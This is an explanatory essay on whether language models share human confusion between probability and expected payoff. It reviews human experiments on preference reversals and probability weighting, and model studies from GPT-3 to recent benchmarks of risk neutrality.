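# Do language model agents inherit human confusion between probability and expected payoff?

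## Probability, payoff and the human errors in question

Anyone who takes a gamble faces two questions: how likely they are to win, and how much money they could win or lose. Psychologists have known since the late 1960s that people are bad at combining the answers. People often prefer an option that wins more often to one that is worth more on average, and they tend to neglect rare events that they know only from experience. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by placing an order or a bet, so whether models make the same errors now matters in practice. Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists gave to people, and there are three competing interpretations of the results: models copy the errors from human text, newer models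 avoid the errors by working out what each option is worth, or models reach similar errors by a different process.

Developers train these models in stages, and a model could pick up or lose the human habits at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Instruction tuning trains it further on example requests and suitable responses, so that it does what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it to give answers that people rate highly. Reasoning training rewards it for working through a problem step by step before it answers. A model with this training is a reasoning model, and one tuned only to follow instructions and chat is a conversational model.

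### Being right and being paid

The standard measure of a gamble is its expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bet wins $1 in 95 rounds out of 100 and loses $30 in the other 5. Its expected value is 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $30 = −$0.55, so the player wins most rounds but loses an average of 55 cents per round. Someone who takes the other side of the bet loses $1 in most rounds but gains an average of 55 cents per round.

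Both sides of this bet have a skewed payoff, meaning that a common small outcome comes with a rare large one, good or bad. Buying a lottery ticket and selling insurance also have skewed payoffs. The skew does not mislead a risk-neutral chooser, who goes by expected value alone. Probability–payoff confusion is the error of judging an option by how often it wins, with too little regard for how much it wins or loses. Someone who makes this error will misjudge both sides of the bet.

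Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, emphasizes the same distinction in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). He points out that people's returns come in dollars or survival, not in probability, and quotes the saying "payoff swamps probability". A forecaster who is wrong most of the time can get rich if the mistakes lose little and the successes earn a lot, while one who is right 99.99% of the time can go bust. Taleb thinks the second kind is more likely to go bust, because the funds that failed in 2008 and 2009 had impeccable records until then. Evidence from one crisis doesn't establish a general rule, but the worked bet above shows how someone who is nearly always right can still go bust.

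Taleb's technical version compares two contracts. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a price passes a certain level, so only the chance of passing it matters. An ordinary ("vanilla") option pays more the further the price goes beyond that level. If the tails get fatter, meaning that extreme moves play a bigger part, the binary option loses value and the vanilla option gains. An event can thus become less likely while a bet on its size becomes worth more, and a forecaster who tracks only the event's probability will miss the increase in the bet's value.

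On this basis, *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) argues that decision science and economics too often use yes-or-no predictions as a stand-in for real payoffs. Taleb argues that skill at yes-or-no questions need not lead to good results, and that under some distributions a good forecasting record may go with worse results. Probability still matters, because expected value depends on both probability and payoff. A person who puts the chance of winning the worked bet at 95% is correct, but makes a mistake if they judge the bet without also considering how much they could win or lose.

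### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people about the same gambles twice, in different words. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. One bet in each pair offered a likely small win (the P-bet) and the other an unlikely large win (the D-bet, which they wrote as "$ bet"). In one pair, the P-bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The D-bet gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

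In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Their choices split roughly evenly, but they priced the D-bets on average $3.56 above expected value and the P-bets 7 cents below it. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put the higher price on the D-bet every time they had chosen the P-bet. Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal.

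Careless answers would also produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled what carelessness alone would produce. They assumed that each student had one true preference and sometimes slipped, either in choosing or in pricing. The model's best fit to the data predicted that reversals in both directions would be equally common. But the students chose the P-bet and priced the D-bet higher in 42.5% of responses, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

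Their explanation is that a person setting a price starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A further experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices, supports this explanation. More people bid higher for the D-bet when its prize was larger relative to the P-bet's (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but this ratio was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). However, choices did depend on the possible loss. Students took the P-bet 73% of the time when the D-bet had the larger possible loss, and only 34% when the P-bet did. The chances of winning barely varied within each type of bet, so the experiment could not show much about their effect. "People choose by probability and price by payoff" is therefore a fair summary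 of this work only if we add that losses also affect choices.

Reversals can cost money. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had three times out of three chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over a bet with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the first bet at 400 points, but the second at 500, then 650, then 550. Someone could sell him the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the trades could be repeated. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this money pump to students who would not give up their reversals. Of the eleven students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the money pump was explained, and two kept their answers.

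Results from students playing for small sums are easy to doubt, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; journal version 1973), in a casino. They set up a computer and a roulette wheel at the Four Queens in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and players staked their own money. The 44 people who finished at least one game included seven who worked as dealers. When players chose the P-bet from a favourable pair, they priced the D-bet higher 81% of the time. When they chose the D-bet, they priced the P-bet higher only 10% of the time. The pattern flipped, as predicted, for unfavourable bets. Players who had chosen the D-bet would pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the P-bet 76% of the time, presumably because they started from its large loss when setting a price. This rules out the explanation that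 gamblers ask high prices to keep more bets to play. The stakes were still modest, at 5 to 25 cents a chip, though one player lost $82.75.

The two bets in each of these pairs had about the same expected value, so choosing the P-bet sacrificed little or none of it. Gambles with several outcomes give better evidence that people chase the chance of winning. In work published in 2005, John Payne gave 375 people a gamble like this one, with five equally likely outcomes: $100, $50, nothing, a loss of $25 and a loss of $50. They could improve it by adding money to one outcome or another. Adding $10 to either the top prize or the outcome that pays nothing raises the expected value by $2, but only the latter raises the chance of winning, from 40% to 60%. Payne's respondents reacted most strongly to changes that created a win or removed a loss. In a second study, with 151 people, a lower chance of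 losing attracted them even when it meant giving up some expected value.

Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel confirmed the habit in three studies that combined choices with eye tracking (*An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions*, 2014). They describe it as a frequent strategy for complicated gambles that mix gains and losses, and found that its use varies with the person and the context. People seem to use it as a shortcut when working out the expected payoff is tedious.

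### Stated odds

People also bend the probabilities themselves. Probability weighting means acting as if a stated probability were larger or smaller than it is, and it is a central part of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose under risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for the weight w that a person gives to a gain of probability p:

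w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly the curve bends. At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains. For losses, they used the same formula with a separate parameter and estimated a median of 0.69.

For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01 to the power 0.61 is about 0.0603 and 0.99 to the same power is about 0.9939, which add up to 1.0541. Raising that total to the power 1/0.61 gives about 1.090, and dividing 0.0603 by 1.090 gives 0.055, so a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%. The same calculation also raises a small chance of 5% to about 13%, but it lowers larger chances, from 50% to about 42% and from 95% to about 79%.

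The figure for 1% needs some care because Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the formula only between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. Their data do show overweighting at 1%, though. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts, and used the choices to work out each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values equally. The median for a 1% chance of $200 was $10, five times the expected value of $2. For a 90% chance of $200, the median was $131, below the expected value of $180.

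Risk preferences reverse for losses. The same students treated a 90% chance of losing $200 as no worse than a sure loss of $155, although the gamble's expected value is −$180. People take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of this pattern.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the curve by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters less the further it is from impossibility or certainty. Going from no chance to a 10% chance feels like a bigger step than going from 30% to 40%, because it makes an impossible outcome possible. A written description probably strengthens this effect, since it gives a rare outcome its own line however rare it is.

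### Learned odds

People usually make decisions without being told the odds. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa the same gambles in one of two forms. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per press, before choosing one for a real payoff.

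| Better option, by expected value | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points | 3 points for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 points | 3 points for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points | 25% chance of 3 points | 64% | 12% |
| Sure loss of 3 points | 10% chance of losing 32 points | 64% | 28% |

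Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if the samplers gave rare events too little weight. This difference between choices made from stated odds and choices made from observed outcomes is called the description–experience gap. Neglecting the rare event led the samplers to the better option in the first row, where that event is the 20% chance of getting nothing.

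Much of the neglect arises because people who try an option only a few times often never see its rare outcome. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The median student drew about seven times from the button that paid 32 points with a 10% chance. Since 0.9^7 is 0.48, a person who draws seven times has almost an even chance of never seeing the prize. The actual share was higher, at 18 students out of 25, no doubt partly because some drew fewer than seven times. In the worked bet at the start of this section, the $30 loss has a 5% chance, and 0.95^20 is 0.36, so more than a third of people who play twenty times will be $20 up and will never have seen the loss. For a 1% event, it takes about 300 trials to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%.

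Those who do see the event tend to see it too seldom. Hertwig and colleagues consider 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, with a 10% chance of the event on each draw. About 285 see it exactly twice, the expected number. Another 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. Recency adds to the problem because people give more weight to the latest outcomes, which are unlikely to include a rare event. In the Haifa data, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

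Later work has found a smaller gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's 2018 paper, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, compared with the original 36. It was about 20 points when one option was a sure thing and, on one of the two measures, almost zero when both were risky. Of 21 earlier studies of recency, ten found the effect, nine did not, and two found the reverse.

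Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of trials, the person never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But small samples cannot be the only cause, since a gap remained in five of six problems even when the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities. The reason for this remaining gap is less clear, but Wulff and colleagues found signs that people also weight a probability differently when they learn it from outcomes, at least in choices between a risky and a sure option.

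The same paper reports that after reading the odds, people typically chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. After sampling, they chose the option with the higher average in their sample 66% of the time, and 89% of the time if the sample had missed an outcome. Many people who "neglect" a rare event are thus averaging correctly over a sample in which it does not appear, and a machine that calculated perfectly from the same short sample would make the same choice.

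### Error or taste

Turning down a bet with a positive expected value is not always a mistake, because a risk-averse person can have good reasons to give up some expected value for certainty. Daniel Bernoulli's classic reason, which Hertwig and colleagues recount, is that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. A household that cannot afford to lose $30 is right to avoid even a favourable bet that risks that much. Of the Haifa students who read the odds, 64% took a sure 3 points over an 80% chance of 4, giving up 0.2 points of expected value. Nobody can tell from that one choice whether they were confused or just cautious.

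The worked bet and its mirror image do better at telling the two apart, provided that the chooser knows the odds.

| Chooser | Wins $1 in 95 cases, loses $30 in 5 | Loses $1 in 95 cases, wins $30 in 5 | Wins $1 in 95 cases, loses $300 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Risk-averse | Refuses | Depends on how averse | Refuses |
| Judges only by how often it wins | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

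Risk aversion cannot justify taking the bet in the first column, because the bet adds risk and loses money on average. Refusing its mirror image is weak evidence of confusion, since a cautious person might do the same. Someone who takes the first bet and refuses its mirror image is probably confused, but they could also answer that way if $30 felt only slightly bigger to them than $10, whether won or lost. The last column helps distinguish these explanations by raising the rare loss to $300, which leaves the chance of winning unchanged but lowers the expected value from −$0.55 to −$14.05. Anyone who weighs payoffs should become less willing to play, so someone whose willingness stays the same is judging the bet by the chance of winning.

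The person must know the odds, because someone who has played twenty rounds without seeing the loss will also accept. Their mistake comes from missing information rather than from failing to multiply probabilities by payoffs, and a longer record or a written statement of the odds would correct it.

Preference reversals can be used to test for inconsistency without deciding how much caution is reasonable. A cautious person may well prefer the P-bet, but should then also ask a higher price for it than for the other bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic note that, for selling prices, no fixed set of values, cautious or bold, can account for choosing one bet but asking more for the other. Even so, they declined to call their students irrational. A rough method of pricing saves effort, and its results may not be much worse than those of an exact method if no one is deliberately exploiting it.

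## The view that models copy human errors from human text

Language models learn from text that is full of human mistakes. Most of the Haifa students who read the odds took a sure 3 points over a gamble worth slightly more on average. A model trained to predict their answers would learn to take the sure points too, because its training rewards the most likely answer rather than the one worth more. Such choices are common in forum posts, investment stories and novels. The training text also includes proverbs about a bird in the hand and psychology papers that report the biased answers in detail. A model could therefore make the human error because it is good at predicting people, without confusing probability and payoff.

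RLHF could add to the problem, because raters who like a sure win will teach a model to recommend one. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) strongly state the view that models copy human errors from text, writing that models have "acquired the many biases of the species that created them". They point to research from years before chatbots that recovered people's unspoken associations about race and gender from word statistics alone, so a bias can evidently pass from text into a machine without anyone intending it.

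Most of the evidence from Marin-Llobet and colleagues concerns social bias, and some of it fits the copying view badly. They report that models' biases are often larger than people's, and that models prefer text written by models to text written by people, a preference models could hardly have learned from human writing. If models copy human errors about gambles, they should be biased in the same direction as people, on the same problems and by roughly the same amount.

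### Early evidence from GPT-3 and GPT-4

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (journal version 2023), gave psychologists' tests to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They began with twelve written puzzles, most of them famous. GPT-3 got six right, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make. But small changes to the puzzles could make it fail. It correctly answered a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, but got it wrong when the cards were listed in a different order. In another puzzle, it gave a 20% chance that a cab in an accident was black, although the text stated that 15% of the city's cabs were blue and 85% were green.

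Binz and Schulz warn that these puzzles may have been in GPT-3's training data. Repeating a well-known wrong answer is a kind of copying, but it tells us little about how the model would handle a new gamble. They therefore also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles from a recent research dataset. The largest version did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance.

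They also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, and it showed three. Its choices changed when the same problem was worded as a loss instead of a gain. It preferred sure outcomes even when they were worth slightly less (the certainty effect). And it gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%. Unlike people, GPT-3 also did not deliberately try the less familiar option in a repeated-choice game. Anyone who argues that models copy human errors from human text has to explain why GPT-3 showed only some of these human tendencies.

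In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023) reasoned that ChatGPT might be biased because it learned from human data and human feedback. The published version covers 18 biases, each tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the standard wording and in two business settings. The models answered as people do in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a correct answer, but more biased on questions of preference. Copying would produce roughly this pattern, since a model can learn correct answers from text but can learn preferences only from those that people express.

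GPT-4's choices between individual gambles fit this view less well. In the original human study, 80% of people took a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but only 8% accepted a sure loss of $3,000 over an 80% chance of losing $4,000. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4, given the same wording, preferred the sure thing both times. In a classic problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, most people choose the certain option when the problem mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, but GPT-4 favoured certainty under both wordings. It also chose a lottery worth $5 on average over a riskier one worth $5.25. GPT-4 was cautious nearly throughout, without the switch between caution and risk seen in most of Tversky and Kahneman's students. Training to give careful answers might explain this better than human text does.

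Familiar wording also seems to have mattered. In an old question about Russian roulette, GPT-4, like people, valued removing the last bullet from the gun more than going from four bullets to three. In the supplier version, production needs both suppliers, and the choice is between cutting one's chance of being late from 2/3 to 1/2 and cutting the other's from 1/6 to zero. GPT-4 correctly preferred to improve the worse supplier. If the delays are independent, that raises the chance of on-time production from 28% to 42%, while fixing the better supplier raises it only to 33%. Calculation can't fully explain this preference, because GPT-4 leaned the same way in a version about technicians where the two improvements were worth the same.

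The closest thing to a skewed payoff in this study is a raffle with a 2.08% chance of a $70 prize, which makes a ticket worth about $1.46. In the standard wording, GPT-4 almost always advised against buying a ticket for $2. When the user already had a ticket and a friend offered $2 for it, GPT-4 always advised keeping it, which gives up 54 cents on average. People showed the same inconsistency in the original experiment, where half of the students would pay $2 for a ticket, but 29 of the 38 who had received one free refused to sell at that price. GPT-4's error resembled the human one in that it valued the ticket more once the user owned it. The size of the prize doesn't explain the error, because GPT-4 would then have recommended buying as well.

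### Whether the wording carries the bias

Testing models on new scenarios avoids the problem of recited answers. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote seven scenarios and tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each scenario offered a sure half point, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, so every option had an expected value of 0.5 points. Payne framed each scenario both as a threat of loss and as an opportunity for gain. Prospect theory predicts that fewer choosers will take the sure half point when the scenario is framed as a threat.

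| Scenario | Chose the safe option under a threat | Chose it under an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| Naval crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% |
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Trade route | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

The prediction held for sport and military crises, failed for business and trade, and was reversed for careers, where all five models made safer choices under the threat. Payne argues from this unevenness that the models were not simply reciting, since a model that had only memorised "gamble when you are losing" would gamble in every story. He proposes that models absorb attitudes to risk from the language people use about each subject, which is bold for sport and prudent for careers. The French version partly supports him, because translation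 alone lowered the share of safe choices under an opportunity from 67.5% to 40.0%.

However, the largest effect in the table may not be a bias. In the threatening version of the championship, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left and has nothing to protect, because losing by 15 is no better than losing by 16. In the other version the scores are level, and any lead is enough to win. Payne kept the points equal across the two versions, but the same points don't help equally toward winning. A sensible coach would therefore gamble in the first version and play safe in the second, and GPT-4o gave much the same reason for its gamble in an answer that Payne prints. Someone whose industry is collapsing may likewise have good reason to take a guaranteed job.

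Payne's other test removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the three options in mathematical notation. The difference between threat and opportunity disappeared, and in 396 of 400 answers the models rated the options equally good. Payne concludes that the bias depends entirely on language. But the prompt also defined an outcome's value as its points and asked for the action with the highest expected value, which told the models to be risk-neutral and reduced the task to arithmetic. To isolate the effect of language, Payne would have needed to remove the story but keep asking "which would you choose?" Binz and Schulz had done roughly that with GPT-3, and Chen and colleagues with GPT-4. Both teams found that the models preferred sure outcomes in lotteries without a story.

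When Payne told the two models to pick one option anyway, they took the sure half point in all 399 usable answers. He interprets this as an existing tendency to avoid variance. It could also be a tendency to pick the first of several equal options, since the sure option always came first. The options in each of his scenarios had the same expected value, so the experiment can't show whether wording would lead a model to accept a worse bet.

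### Copying what the prompt reports

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested copying more directly by telling models how people behave and then asking the models to choose. They sum up the simple copying view as "LLM see, LLM do". The study used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and ran each model 100 separate times in each condition.

The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. The prompt included a statement that people favour one of them, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 coins of one currency or the other with equal chance and a sure sum in a single currency. When the sure sum was 10 coins, both options had the same expected value, and the model copied the human preference in 37.5% of runs, taking the sure sum if it was in the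 popular currency but not otherwise. When the sure sum was 5 coins, taking it halved the expected value, and the model copied the preference in only 17.0% of runs.

In the second study, the reported choices revealed no preference between the currencies. People had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as would anyone who valued the two equally. The models still favoured the currency that people had picked, about as strongly as before, and again less so when choosing it lowered their expected value. In every run, GPT-4o's explanation described people as preferring that currency. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, which is a little harsh. Their prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", and people chose the same currency in every example that followed, so a human reader might well have drawn the same conclusion.

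The third study examined loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The models read a report of an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse six coin tosses. Each toss won $6 on tails and lost between $2 and $7 on heads. In one version of the report, most people refused to risk $5 to win $6, while in the other, 80% accepted. Models that had read about cautious people accepted fewer of the tosses themselves. The number of people in the report, either 43 or 10,583, made no significant difference.

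Yechiam and Tarabeih see the models' indifference to sample size as a sign of shallow copying. This is fair for small differences, because a result of 60% among 43 people can easily be 7 points off by chance. But the two reports differed by 40 points on the $5 toss, and 43 people are enough to detect a gap that large. It is odder that other people's preferences influenced the models' choices at all.

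In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of a real paper before facing similar coin tosses. Three such papers had pooled earlier experiments and reported different estimates of the loss-aversion parameter, or how many times more heavily people weigh a loss than an equal gain.

| What the model read | Parameter reported for people | GPT-4o's parameter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 |
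| Abstract reporting almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Nothing | – | 1.09 |

An abstract that described loss aversion as a bias made GPT-4o much more loss-averse, raising its loss-aversion parameter to 1.79. A chooser who refuses to risk $4 to win $6, a bet worth $1 on average, would get about the same value. The full paper had a weaker effect than its abstract, giving a parameter of 1.52. Qwen changed little, with 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

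The size of GPT-4o's shift is partly due to the instructions, which told the models to answer "using only the information provided below". Given a summary of how people treat losses, a model could reasonably follow that instruction by answering as those people would. Because the control group received neither the summary nor the instruction, the experiment does not separate the effect of reading the summary from the effect of being told to rely on it.

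A small change also weakened copying. When GPT-4o answered all six tosses of the third study together instead of one at a time, the report about people affected its answers only for the toss with equal gains and losses, where accepting and refusing are worth the same. Seeing all the tosses together apparently kept the model closer to expected value. In the original version, GPT-4o copied more at a $5 loss, where refusing gives up 50 cents on average, than at a $6 loss, where refusing gives up nothing.

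All six gambles gave an even chance of winning, so none had a skewed payoff, and a chooser who judged only by how often a bet wins would have treated them all alike. GPT-4o and Qwen accepted gambles with small possible losses and refused those with large ones, so the payoffs affected their choices. Loss aversion is a different error from confusing probability with payoff, and a model could easily show one without the other.

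### Copying in context and inheritance through training

Yechiam and Tarabeih put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they observed copying in context, which lasts only while the text is in the context. The view that models copy human errors from human text usually means that training stores the bias in the model, so that it appears whatever the prompt contains. Copying in context is a real concern for agents, which read web pages and reports before they act, but it is not evidence that models inherit the bias through training.

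The control group, in which GPT-4o read no abstract, is evidence against this view. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe the model's score of 1.09 as a very minor loss-aversion bias, but their method gives 1.10 to a risk-neutral player who turns down even bets. Such a player accepts a $5 loss against a $6 gain and refuses a $6 loss, and the score is the average of 6/5 and 6/6. Loss aversion is a staple of economics writing, so GPT-4o's training data must have included many discussions of it. If those had affected the model as a single abstract did, it would have been far more loss-averse in the control group.

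A proper test of inheritance has to change the training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came closest to this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two open models with different pretraining, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of examples that had been used to teach them to follow instructions. They trained each model on both sets, three times per set, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The fit is loose, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

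This places the main source of the biases in pretraining, as the copying view requires, but it doesn't show that human choices in the text were responsible. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, and Itzhak and colleagues leave open which feature of pretraining matters. Simple copying doesn't easily explain one of their results. On the certainty effect, where a positive score means the human bias and a negative score its opposite, T5 scored +0.17 after its original instruction training and OLMo scored −0.13, although both had learned from huge amounts of human writing.

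Models also imitate people poorly when asked to. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real people and asked the models to predict those people's lottery choices. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the people had made. Their predictions were worse in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the choices of a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, across many gambles with three outcomes. Neither prospect theory nor the standard economic theory of risk matched the results. If human text were enough to pass on human errors, it would also be hard to explain why some newer models are close to risk-neutral.

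### Human-like choices from arithmetic alone

The cleanest experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on text that contains human choices and one on text that doesn't. That is too expensive for large models, but Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, did something like the second half on a small scale. They trained a very small language model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million lines of arithmetic such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. Calculating expected value requires this kind of arithmetic. The training data contained no sentences and no records of human choices.

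Zhu and colleagues then froze the model and fed it the expected-value sums for gambles that people had faced in earlier experiments. They recorded its internal state for each option, a list of 320 numbers, without asking it to choose. They fitted a statistical formula that predicted from these numbers how often people had picked each option. The larger of their two collections of gambles comes from the dataset that Binz and Schulz used on GPT-3.

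| Basis of the prediction | Variation in human choices explained, larger collection | Smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, true-to-life numbers | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Arithmetic model, true-to-life numbers but corrupted answers | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Arithmetic model before training | 21.0% | 28.4% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | 54.2% |
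| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | 43.9% |
| Internal state of Llama 3 (70B) | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| Choices of Llama 3 (70B) | 14.2% | 8.3% |

A model trained only on arithmetic thus predicted human gambling better than prospect theory did. Part of the reason seems to be that probabilities and amounts appeared in this version of the training data about as often as they do in real life, judging by English phrases for probability and payments from British bank accounts. About 60% of the probabilities were within 0.1 of 0 or 1. A network trained on them gets a lot of practice distinguishing 1% from 2% but little distinguishing 41% from 42%, so it probably learns to represent the first difference as larger.

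When Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's internal representation of each probability to a single number, the results followed Tversky and Kahneman's curve for human probability weighting, with a γ of 0.58 compared with 0.61 in people. Amounts of money showed a similar pattern, with large sums squeezed together and losses counting for more than gains. These distortions were weaker in the model trained on evenly spread numbers and in Llama 3.

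The comparison with prospect theory favors the arithmetic model, because the formula could use hundreds of numbers, while prospect theory has only a handful of parameters. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this, but the model with corrupted answers still explained 61.4% in the larger collection, so a good part of the fit there can't come from correct arithmetic. The researchers also used human choices in the last step, to fit the formula. The experiment therefore shows that the model's representation of numbers is distorted in a human-like way, but not that the model would gamble like a person. People still had some influence on the model, since their habits determined which numbers were common.

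Even so, the result weakens the case that a model whose choices look human must have copied them from people. A network can develop something like human probability weighting through training on arithmetic with the numbers that come up in everyday life, and people may develop it in a similar way. Internet training data contains both such arithmetic and accounts of people's choices, so a large model's behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

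The last two rows of the table suggest that a model can absorb a lot about people without much of it affecting what the model does. Llama 3's internal state held enough information to predict human choices well. But when it read the gambles in words and picked an option, its choices matched people's far less closely than a plain comparison of expected values did.

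## The view that newer models compute expected value

People use shortcuts for complicated gambles partly because working out the expected payoff is tedious, but a language model can write out the calculation in one line. The second view is that newer models do this calculation and act on the result. If so, the human-like errors of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

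The best evidence for this view comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in November. The study covers models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5.

### The price of a coin toss

The study measures certainty equivalents. In the basic gamble, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise, so the gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. The tokens cannot buy anything. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one and asked about each amount 50 times. They then fitted a smooth curve to the share of sure choices at each amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

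A risk-neutral model should gamble when the sure amount is 9 tokens, take the sure amount when it is 11, and be indifferent at 10. The newest models take the sure 10, so their estimated switch from gambling to the sure amount falls halfway between 9 and 10. The experiment can't locate the switch more precisely, so the study counts a result of about 9.5 as risk-neutral.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent for a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would therefore have swapped the gamble for a sure 8 tokens. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for people gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, and they estimated that people value a gain of x dollars as x to the power 0.88, so a typical person's certainty equivalent for this gamble would be about 7.5. One gamble can't show that GPT-4.1 was cautious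 for the same reasons as people, but GPT-5.6 was clearly not cautious in the same way.

OpenAI's smallest ("nano") models at first became more cautious, going from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 at GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, models of every size were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The basic prompt only asked the model to consider which option was better for it, whereas Payne's test in mathematical notation told models to maximise expected value. Still, a model has little reason to be careful with tokens that buy nothing.

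### Why a calculation gives steady answers

The models' answers also became more consistent over the same generations. They varied less when Mikaelson and colleagues repeated a question, reordered the options or changed the format of the reply. The study proposes that calculating expected value explains both this consistency and the models' risk neutrality. The wording of a question can shift a judgment, but it doesn't change the result of a calculation such as half of 20. A model that calculates will therefore give consistent, risk-neutral answers even if it has no settled attitude to risk.

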